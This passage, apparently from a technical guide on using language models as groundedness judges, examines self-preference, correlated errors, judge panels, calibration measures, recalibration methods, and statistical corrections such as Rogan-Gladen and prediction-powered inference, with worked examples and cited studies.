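| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.0% | 83.6% | 90.2% |

GPT-4o scored its own answers lower than any other grader did, 15 points below Gemini 1.5 Pro's score. A developer who switched the grader from GPT-4o to Gemini to avoid self-grading would have seen the score go up.

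The table can't establish which models favour themselves, because each score has a margin of error of two to three points. Claude appears to favour itself in the table, where it ranked its own answers first while the other two judges ranked Gemini's first. But on the private prompts, Claude ranked Gemini's answers slightly above its own, and GPT-4o moved its own answers from last to first. The difference between judges' scores for the same answers is much more stable. On the private prompts, Gemini still scored GPT-4o's answers 12 points higher than GPT-4o did.

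### Shared blind spots

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

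Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, more often made the same errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. Models from the judge's own developer often gained the most. Models more accurate than the judge lost points when they were right and the judge was wrong.

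Other studies have also found that different models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, though this finding is based on only 46 questions.

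A groundedness judge can read the source, which should correct many of its false beliefs. Those beliefs are most likely to cause errors where the source omits the relevant fact, as with the tower's designer. Most judges in the PARCEL test filled one such gap with correct knowledge of traffic law, but a judge that fills gaps with false beliefs will pass the same errors that a similar model tends to write.

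### How many opinions does a panel provide?

Evaluators often use panels of judges to counter both self-preference and blind spots. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the test of this approach that is closest to groundedness scoring. Kohli gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary text.

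A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made independent mistakes, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

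Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of judges:

effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a slightly better figure of 3.5 for a panel of ten open models, and found that varying the model family, the style of prompt or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

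Shared errors don't always raise a score. In about half of the mistakes shared by all nine of Kohli's judges, the judges marked a contradiction where people found none. A groundedness judge that made this mistake on a supported claim would wrongly lower the score.

### Filtering and scoring with the same judge

Selection can produce a perfect score even if the judge has no self-preference. For example, suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.5 grades 1,000 answers, 80% of which are grounded. Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost the same error rates in the first FACTS test.

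| | Grounded | Ungrounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Judge passes | 760 | 100 | 860 |
| Judge rejects | 40 | 100 | 140 |

The developer keeps the 860 answers that passed. If the judge gives the same verdicts again, it will score the kept set 1.0, but only 760/860 = 88% of those answers are grounded. That is higher than the 80% before filtering, but the second score does not measure how many answers are grounded. If only half of the original answers had been grounded, the kept set would still have scored 1.0, with 66% of it grounded. A repeat score slightly below 1.0 would show only that the judge's verdicts vary between runs.

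The same thing happens when a system has the writer retry until the judge passes an answer. If each attempt has an 80% chance of being grounded, 88% of the final answers will be grounded. For a question that the source barely covers, the chance might be only 20% per attempt. Then only 32% of the final answers will be grounded, though the judge will give all of them full marks.

A second judge catches fewer of the first judge's mistakes when their errors are correlated. If it had the same error rates but made independent mistakes, it would score the kept set 0.90, much closer to the true value. If it missed every ungrounded answer that the first judge missed, it would pass all 100 of them and score the set 0.96.

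### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | Self-preference | Shared blind spots | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide who wrote the answer | Removes the effect of labels | No effect | No effect |
| Use another developer's model | Removes most of it | Helps somewhat | Helps if that model did not do the filtering |
| Use a panel | Reduces it | Helps somewhat | Helps if the panel did not do the filtering |
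| Have people check a random sample | Removes it | Removes most of them | Removes it if the sample comes from the kept answers |

Hiding who wrote an answer is easy, but a judge may still respond to a familiar style. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, which cut Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting is risky when scoring groundedness, though, because it may add or drop a claim. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason first reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in others. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by having judges compare two answers on five separate qualities, but this method doesn't carry over directly to a judge that sees one answer at a time.

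A judge from another developer can't favour its own text if it wrote none of the answers. It may still favour a model that learned from its outputs, according to earlier research cited by Pombal and colleagues. The new judge also needs to be good at the task, since the FACTS scores show that changing judges can easily replace a small bias with a larger one.

Using a panel of judges dilutes self-preference. FACTS Grounding averages the scores of three judges, so a 3-point bonus from a model's own verdicts adds only 1 point to its final score. Models without a judge on the panel get no such bonus. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that the main benefit came from including good judges. Kohli notes that an influential 2024 study in favour of panels compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat than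 the best one.

Of these remedies, only a human check deals with all three effects, provided the checkers read the source and look at answers the judge has passed. Automatic scores can reduce the checking needed, but not by much when a model grades itself. Kohli cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the filtering example, someone who checked just 100 of the 860 kept answers against their sources would expect to find about 12 ungrounded ones, despite the perfect score.

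## Does a score of 0.95 mean a 95% chance of being grounded?

A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being grounded only if the score is a probability and people who check answers with that score find about 95% of them grounded. If a judge gives 0.95 to an answer with 20 claims, the number could mean any of three things.

| Reading | What 0.95 asserts | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | The source supports 19 of the 20 claims. | Count the supported claims in this answer. |
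| Probability | The answer has a 95% chance of being fully grounded. | Collect many answers with this score and see whether 95% are grounded. |
| Grade | The judge thinks the answer is very good. | Compare it with people's grades. |

If the score is the share of an answer's claims that the source supports, an answer with 19 of 20 claims supported scores 0.95, even though it has no chance of being fully grounded.

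A score can be calibrated in the strict sense only if it is a probability, because only probabilities predict how often something will happen. Some products do present their scores as probabilities. Vectara's *Hallucination Evaluation*, the documentation for a commercial checking service, describes a score of 0.95 as a 95% likelihood that a summary is free of hallucinations.

It also matters whether the probability applies to a single claim or to the whole answer, because an answer with many claims is less likely to be fully grounded than any one of its claims.

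### How to measure calibration

A judge is calibrated on a set of answers if, for every score *s* that it gives,

P(grounded | score = *s*) = *s*

A score can be read as a probability only if, for example, 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are grounded. To test this, people label a sample of answers as grounded or not. The evaluator then groups the answers by score and compares each group's average score with the share labeled grounded. The table shows an invented sample of 1,000 answers.

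| Score | Answers | Grounded | Share grounded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 480 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |share grounded in group *i* − average score in group *i*|

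In this example, the scores differ from the observed frequencies by an average of 14 percentage points (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.14).

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, which is 1 for a grounded answer and 0 for an ungrounded one:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (score − outcome)²

This judge has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A grounded answer with a score of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum of squared errors, but an ungrounded one adds 0.9025. The 120 ungrounded answers with a score of 0.95 therefore account for more than half of the total.

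A judge can rank answers perfectly even when its scores are poor estimates of the chance that an answer is grounded. Suppose half the answers in a set are grounded, and a judge gives 0.99 to all of those and 0.95 to the rest. A developer could separate the two groups with a cut-off of 0.97. But none of the answers that score 0.95 are grounded, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.48.

A judge can also have perfect calibration error without being able to tell good answers from bad ones. If 95% of the answers in a set are grounded, a judge that always returns 0.95 has an ECE of zero. Its Brier score also looks excellent, at 0.0475. The Brier score is still the better guide, because a judge that separated the answers correctly could lower it to zero, while the ECE is already zero and can't improve. Afrin and Shihab (2026) use the Brier score as a main measure in *When Accuracy Gaps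 Fail to Certify*, partly for this reason.

Calibration also depends on which answers are scored. If the same constant judge scores a set in which only half the answers are grounded, its ECE rises from zero to 0.45.

Small samples make this hard to measure. If 38 of 40 answers that score 0.95 are grounded, the observed share is 95%, but the true share could plausibly be from 84% to 99%. With 380 of 400, the range narrows to between 92% and 97%.

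### Where the number comes from

Evaluators can get a probability from a judge in three ways. They can ask the judge to state its confidence, read the probability it assigned to the word "supported", or run it several times and calculate the share of runs that give the same verdict. Ten runs can't produce a 0.95, since that share only moves in steps of 0.1.

A judge's stated confidence usually refers to its verdict, so a verdict of "unsupported" with 95% confidence implies an estimated 5% chance that the claim is grounded. A dashboard that shows only the confidence would display 0.95 both for that claim and for one judged "supported" with 95% confidence.

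Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the three methods on a test of choosing between answers, not of groundedness. The test has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong, to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. With stated confidence, the ECE of the 14 models ranged from about 12 to 74 percentage points. Stated confidence gave the smallest error for six of the eight models tested with all three methods. For GPT-4.1, the error was 26 points with stated confidence, 35 with ten repeated runs and 34 with token probabilities.

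Repeated runs estimate confidence poorly when a model makes the same mistake every time. GPT-4o chose the right answer in about half of the pairs, and its ECE with repeated runs was 47 points, so it must have given nearly unanimous verdicts on many pairs it got wrong.

The largest errors in this study are weak evidence about groundedness judges. Mistral-Nemo, with an error of 74 points, chose the right answer only 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The pairs were deliberately hard, and a judge that usually fails at a task will seem overconfident unless it reports very low confidence.

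Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, also studied preferences. ("Best of N" means generating several answers to a prompt and keeping the one a judge rates highest.) In one experiment with 490 pairs of answers, Landesberg asked a judge for the probability that answer A was better than answer B, and compared its stated probabilities with the token probabilities for "A" and "B".

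| Range of probabilities | Stated: average | Stated: A was better | Token: average | Token: A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average gap was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These averages weight each row equally, so they aren't ECEs. Most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8. Landesberg's explanation is that when a model must reply with a single letter, its answer is already settled by the time it produces that letter, whereas asking for a probability makes it take the alternatives into account. Stated probabilities were still far from reliable. When the judge's stated probability that A was better was around 69%, A was better less than half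 the time.

Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic has never provided them for its Claude models, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI offers them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. Developers who use these models as judges often have to rely on the model's stated confidence or on repeated runs instead.

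### Why stated figures bunch near the top

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings.

| Model | Most common figure | Share of replies |
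|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% |

These favourite scores were higher than the models' actual accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct on 79% of the questions where it gave 100, and GPT-5.2 was correct on 85% of those where it gave 95. The models were rating their own answers rather than checking claims against a source, so these percentages may not apply to groundedness scores, but groundedness scores probably also cluster on a few round numbers. When GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 in Landesberg's study, it used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied about 67% of the time.

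Dai and Wang suggest that models favour certain numbers partly because those numbers appear more often in the text they learn from. A model may produce "95" because it is a common way to express confidence. To test this, they changed the scale. When it started at 60 instead of 0, the replies stayed near the top instead of spreading out over the new range, and models still preferred round numbers even on unusual scales such as 0 to 73.

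When scores bunch together, a small change in the cut-off can change the result for many answers. If a groundedness judge gave 95 as often as GPT-5.2 did, raising the pass mark from 95 to 96 would reject another 42% of answers. Bunching also makes calibration hard to measure, because most of the score groups below the top contain few answers or none.

Every model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang measure this with a ratio that is 1 when a model's confidence makes full use of the information behind its answers. On the 0 to 20 scale, the ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 was worse than either.

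### How well calibrated are groundedness judges?

Hsiao's September 2026 study provides the most direct evidence on groundedness. Ten leading models judged whether a source supported each of 2,700 claims and sentences from AggreFact, a human-labeled benchmark. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, with instructions to reserve 95 and above for "trivially obvious" cases.

Hsiao then tried a longer prompt that added a warning beginning, "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations." It also told the judge to argue that the claim was supported, then that it wasn't, before deciding. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points, calculated using groups of equal size, and the change in balanced accuracy.

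| Judge | Error, plain prompt | Error, longer prompt | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Older models* | | | |
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 4.1 | −1.1 |
| o1 | 11.0 | 5.8 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2 | 4.4 | −2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4 | 5.9 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 13.5 | −2.7 |
| *Newer models* | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 7.6 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 9.1 | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1 | 3.3 | +1.1 |
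| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 8.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.2 | −0.3 |

The longer prompt reduced the error for every model. Hsiao emphasizes that newer models kept their accuracy with the longer prompt, while older ones lost some. But the newer models weren't better calibrated. The average error was 11.3 points for the older models and 11.0 for the newer ones with the plain prompt, and 6.7 and 7.9 with the longer one.

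Nearly all the improvement came from the warning. Telling the judge to argue both sides hardly changed the error when Hsiao tested it alone, and adding it to the warning made GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 about two points worse. The warning presumably works because these judges were overconfident on AggreFact. On a set of easier claims, the same warning might make a judge underconfident.

These errors are averages over the whole scale, so the error at 0.95 could be larger or smaller. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was especially overconfident at the bottom of the scale, meaning the source supported more of the claims it rejected than its scores implied. A developer who cares about high scores needs to check the top group separately.

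Hsiao also concludes that stated confidence is now a better signal than token probabilities on OpenAI's newer models. That comparison measured how well each method ranked news summaries, using human ratings of consistency, coherence and relevance. It therefore doesn't establish which method gives better-calibrated groundedness scores.

### Recalibrating a score

If a judge is consistently overconfident, a developer can use a labelled sample to convert its raw scores into more accurate probabilities. Correcting an average is a different task and requires only the judge's overall error rates.

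The simplest method is temperature scaling, which pulls every score towards 0.5 or pushes it away by the same rule:

new score = σ(logit(*s*) / *T*)

Here logit(*s*) is ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), σ is its inverse, and *T* is a single number chosen to fit the labelled sample. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small model trained to decide whether answers are correct, and reports that the model's probabilities were already reasonably calibrated and became almost perfectly calibrated with *T* = 1.75. With that setting, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.84.

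Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each raw score with the share of labelled answers with that score that were grounded, but a higher raw score can never get a lower result. Where the sample would break that rule, the method merges neighbouring scores and gives them their combined share, as it does with 0.80 and 0.90 in this invented example.

| Raw score | Grounded in labelled sample | Share | New score |
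|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Temperature scaling doesn't change how a judge ranks answers, and isotonic regression changes the ranking only by creating ties. If a judge's scores don't distinguish grounded answers from ungrounded ones, recalibration will only make the scores reflect that uncertainty more accurately.

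Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, tried isotonic regression on groundedness scores. Their system, LLM Jury-on-Demand, predicts which of ten judges are most likely to agree with people about a given answer and averages those judges' scores. They recalibrated each judge on each dataset and measured the rank correlation between the system's scores and human ratings.

| Data | Before | After |
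|---|---|---|
| Groundedness, all datasets | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Groundedness, CAQA | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Groundedness, HaluEval | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Groundedness, RAGTruth | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Completeness of summaries | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The overall correlation for groundedness rose slightly, but not on any single dataset. Recalibrating each dataset separately probably made scores easier to compare across datasets without improving the ranking of answers within any of them. The gain is also about the size of the normal variation between runs in the main experiment. Recalibration made some judges' scores completely uninformative. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, gave every RAGTruth answer the same score, much like the judge that always returns 0.95.

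Rank correlation doesn't measure whether a score of 0.95 corresponds to a 95% chance of being grounded, so these results don't show whether the new scores were better probabilities.

A classifier can be well calibrated and still miss most errors. *HHEM v2* describes Vectara's classifier, whose raw scores were mostly close to 0 or 1 before Vectara calibrated them on AggreFact and on RAGTruth's summaries. The classifier caught only 10.8% of the hallucinations in those same RAGTruth summaries. When scores are calibrated, 70% of the summaries that score 0.7, for example, are grounded. A pass mark of 0.5, which Vectara suggests as a starting point, accepts all of them, including the 30% that are not grounded.

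### Does a recalibration work on other kinds of text?

A developer might recalibrate a judge on a public benchmark and then use it on a company's contracts. Afrin and Shihab tested how well this kind of transfer works, but their judges estimated whether answers were correct, not whether a source supported them. Their September 2026 audit covers 13 judges and 1,176 transfers between eight domains, including mathematics, summaries and computer code.

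The main results come from 448 transfers with eight small judges. Afrin and Shihab count a recalibration as harmful if its Brier score in the new domain is worse than that of the raw scores. Platt scaling, in the table, is temperature scaling with a second adjustable number that shifts all the scores up or down.

| Method | Labels from | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
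| Isotonic regression | Old domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling | Old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | Old domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | New domain (16 answers) | −0.171 | 9% |

Isotonic regression improved the scores on average but made them worse in a third of the transfers. A flexible method like this can fit too closely to the old domain, including how many of its answers were correct. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it carries over less from the old domain. Using 16 labelled answers from the new domain worked better than any of the methods that used labels from other domains.

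Platt scaling borrowed from another domain may do more harm to better judges. It was harmful in 55% of transfers among four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose raw scores were more accurate. It also worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's average Brier score by 0.052, whereas Platt scaling with 16 labels from the new domain improved it by the same amount. The Claude result covers one judge and only 40 questions per domain, so the exact figures are uncertain.

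Comparing the two domains isn't a reliable way to predict which transfers will fail. Afrin and Shihab found that Platt scaling tended to do worse when the shares of correct answers in the old and new domains were further apart, but the correlation was only 0.25, too weak to rule out chance. With answers from a different model, the correlation fell to 0.09.

They also prove that unlabelled answers from the new domain can't guarantee a fix. Imagine two companies whose answers and raw scores look identical, but 25% of the answers are grounded at one and 75% at the other. Without labels, any method must give both companies the same probability. The safest choice is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.25 for both.

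A developer who recalibrates a judge should also reconsider the pass mark. Afrin and Shihab kept theirs at 0.5 while Platt scaling, fitted on the other domains, lowered many scores. The share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the penalty for the resulting decisions, under a scheme they had set in advance, rose from 0.507 to 0.728. In the isotonic example above, the highest possible score after recalibration is 0.85, so a pass mark of 0.95 would reject every answer.

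## What true rate can lie behind an average near 1.0?

An average is easier to correct than an individual score. If each answer is either grounded or not, and the judge either passes or rejects it, a developer can estimate the true share of grounded answers from just the average score and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. When the average is close to 1.0, the estimate depends heavily on specificity, which is harder to measure than sensitivity.

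### From the raw score to the true rate

Let θ be the true share of grounded answers, *q*₁ the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share *q*₁ of the grounded answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − *q*₀ of the ungrounded ones. The expected raw score *p* is therefore

*p* = *q*₁ × θ + (1 − *q*₀) × (1 − θ)

Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are grounded, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.6. It passes 760 grounded answers and 80 ungrounded ones, for a raw score of 0.84. Solving the equation for θ recovers the true rate:

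θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here the correction gives 0.44/0.55 = 0.80. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models used as judges.

The denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is the difference between how often the judge passes grounded answers and how often it passes ungrounded ones. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that guesses has a J of 0. If the true rate falls by 10 points, the raw score falls by only 10 × J points, so when J is low, most of the drop doesn't appear in the raw score.

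### One raw score, three judges

Suppose three judges each give a raw score of 0.97 to a different set of 1,000 answers. All three have a sensitivity of 0.99, but their specificities differ.

| Specificity | True grounded rate | Ungrounded answers | Ungrounded answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 22 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 41 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 0.86 | 143 | 121 |

Depending on the judge, the same 0.97 can mean that one answer in 45 is ungrounded, or one in seven. A specificity of 0.15 is also realistic, since Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected only 10 of the 68 ungrounded answers in the second FACTS test. Such a judge would score a perfectly grounded set at 0.99 and a set with one ungrounded answer in seven at 0.97, so a 2-point drop in its raw score corresponds to a 14-point drop in the true rate.

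A developer can also use the equation in reverse to set a target score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on how many failures the judge may report. If at least 95% of answers must be grounded, the raw score has to reach 0.946 when the judge's specificity is 0.9, 0.966 when it is 0.5, and 0.983 when it is 0.15. These thresholds leave no margin for chance, so the score would need to be somewhat higher in practice.

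A judge that passes every answer has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Its raw score is 1.0 whether all of the answers are grounded or none are, so the score contains no information about them and the correction gives 0/0. The same is true of a judge that passes a random 97% of answers without reading them, although a score of 0.97 looks more credible than a perfect one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the correction assumes the judge does better than random guessing.

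### When the raw score is too low

False alarms can pull a raw score below the true rate. They matter most when nearly all the answers are grounded, because there are then many answers to reject by mistake and few to pass by mistake. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate equals

(1 − *q*₀) / (2 − *q*₀ − *q*₁)

The balance point is the true rate at which the raw score is correct on average. Above that rate the raw score is too low on average, and below it too high. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the balance point is 0.75. If 95% of answers were grounded, the average raw score from this judge would be 0.87.

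GPT-5 is an extreme case, with a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.68 in the second FACTS test. At those rates, a raw score of 0.70 would correct to a true rate of 0.93, and even a perfectly grounded set would score only 0.73 on average.

The correction can also give an impossible rate, above 1, when the raw score is higher than the judge's measured sensitivity. For example, if GPT-5 scored a new set of answers at 0.97, the formula would return about 1.6. A small excess may be due to chance, but one this large would show that the judge behaves differently on the new answers, so the developer would need to measure its error rates again.

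Some researchers replace an impossible value with the nearest possible one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and set the corrected share of similar pairs to zero whenever it came out negative. The equivalent for a groundedness score is to report 1.0 when the corrected score is above 1.0. Readers should also see the uncapped value, because without it a failed correction looks like a perfect result.

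### How wide is the interval?

The corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. The judge scored a limited number of answers, and people labelled a limited number to measure its error rates. The variance that Lee and colleagues derive has a term for the raw score and one for each error rate:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / J²

where *n* is the number of answers the judge scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of ungrounded and grounded answers in the labelled sample. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. Before calculating it, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary passes and rejections to each count, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples, and they shift its centre slightly.

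For example, take a raw score of 0.97 on 1,000 answers and a labelled sample the size of the one in the second FACTS test, with 68 ungrounded answers and 252 grounded ones. Suppose the judge rejected 34 of the 68 and passed 249 of the 252. The corrected rate is 0.96. After the small-sample adjustments, the three terms are:

| Source of uncertainty | Term, in millionths | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
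| Raw score, from 1,000 answers | 30.7 | 33% |
| Specificity, from 68 labels | 3.9 | 4% |
| Sensitivity, from 252 labels | 57.0 | 62% |

They add up to 91.6 millionths. J is 0.484, so dividing by J² gives a variance of 0.00039, a standard error of 0.020 and a margin of 0.039. The interval runs from 0.93 to 1.00, capped there because no rate can be higher. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's actual results, the same 249 of 252 but only 10 of 68, the corrected rate is 0.87 and the interval runs from 0.74 to 1.00. A raw score of 0.97 from that judge is therefore compatible with one answer in four being ungrounded.

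Scoring more answers wouldn't narrow the intervals much. With an unlimited number, the term for the raw score would disappear, but the interval would still run from 0.94 to 1.00 in the first example and from 0.78 to 1.00 for Gemini. The remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled sample, and only more human labels can reduce it.

This calculation treats the answers as independent. If many of them draw on the same document, or if the evaluator scores separate claims from the same answers, the true interval is wider. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers, with all their comments, instead of individual pairs.

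### Ungrounded examples are scarce

Specificity contributes only 4% of the uncertainty in the example because the sample contains 68 ungrounded answers. If 96% of a system's answers are grounded, people would have to label about 1,700 randomly chosen answers to find that many ungrounded ones. A random sample of 30 would have a 29% chance of containing none, and the judge's specificity would then be unknown.

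The corrected rate can be meaningless when specificity is measured on only a handful of ungrounded examples. With three examples, the measured specificity can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For a raw score of 0.97 and a sensitivity of 0.99, the corrected rates would be an impossible 3.0, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.98, respectively.

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, ran into this problem with models that recommend products, films and businesses. A judge model checked whether each recommended title existed in the catalogue. On films, the four models invented 0.6% to 2.7% of titles, and the labelled sample contained three invented ones. After the correction, three of the four rates fell below zero, which would mean that more than 100% of the titles were real. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result.

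Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the mix of labels deliberately. Their rule is approximate, but in the example with 320 labels it gives a target of about 47 ungrounded answers, whereas a random sample would contain about 13. Evaluators can't get the extra examples by labelling only answers that the judge rejected, because the judge's specificity would then appear perfect. They could instead label answers from a weaker system or insert errors, provided those errors are about as hard for the judge to detect as real ones.

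### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the two error rates. People label a random sample of the answers, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the raw score:

θ = raw score − (judge's pass rate in the sample − people's pass rate in the sample)

Suppose the raw score is 0.97, and people check 200 of the answers. If the judge passed 194 of them and people pass 188, the judge's rate is 3 points too high and the corrected rate is 0.94.

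A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the weight given to the judge. It subtracts the judge's pass rate on the sample from its pass rate on the other answers, multiplies the difference by a factor λ, and adds the result to the human pass rate on the sample. For a poor judge, λ is close to 0, so the estimate is almost the same as one based on the human labels alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with a large random sample, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge. They also compared the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with labels for only 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each set. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, and the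 widest of these rules out almost nothing. However, the judges were poor, with a J of at most 0.46, and Rogan-Gladen loses the most precision with poor judges because it divides by J.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much a judge adds to a set of human labels:

effective labels = *m* / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *m*/*N*))

where *m* is the number of labelled answers, *N* the total and ρ the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. The table applies it to the three judges with a raw score of 0.97, for 100 labels among 1,000 answers.

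| Specificity | ρ² | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 217 labels |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 141 labels |
| 0.15 | 0.08 | 108 labels |

Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to be worth using. The judge with a specificity of 0.15 adds almost nothing to the labels, even though it agrees with people on most answers.

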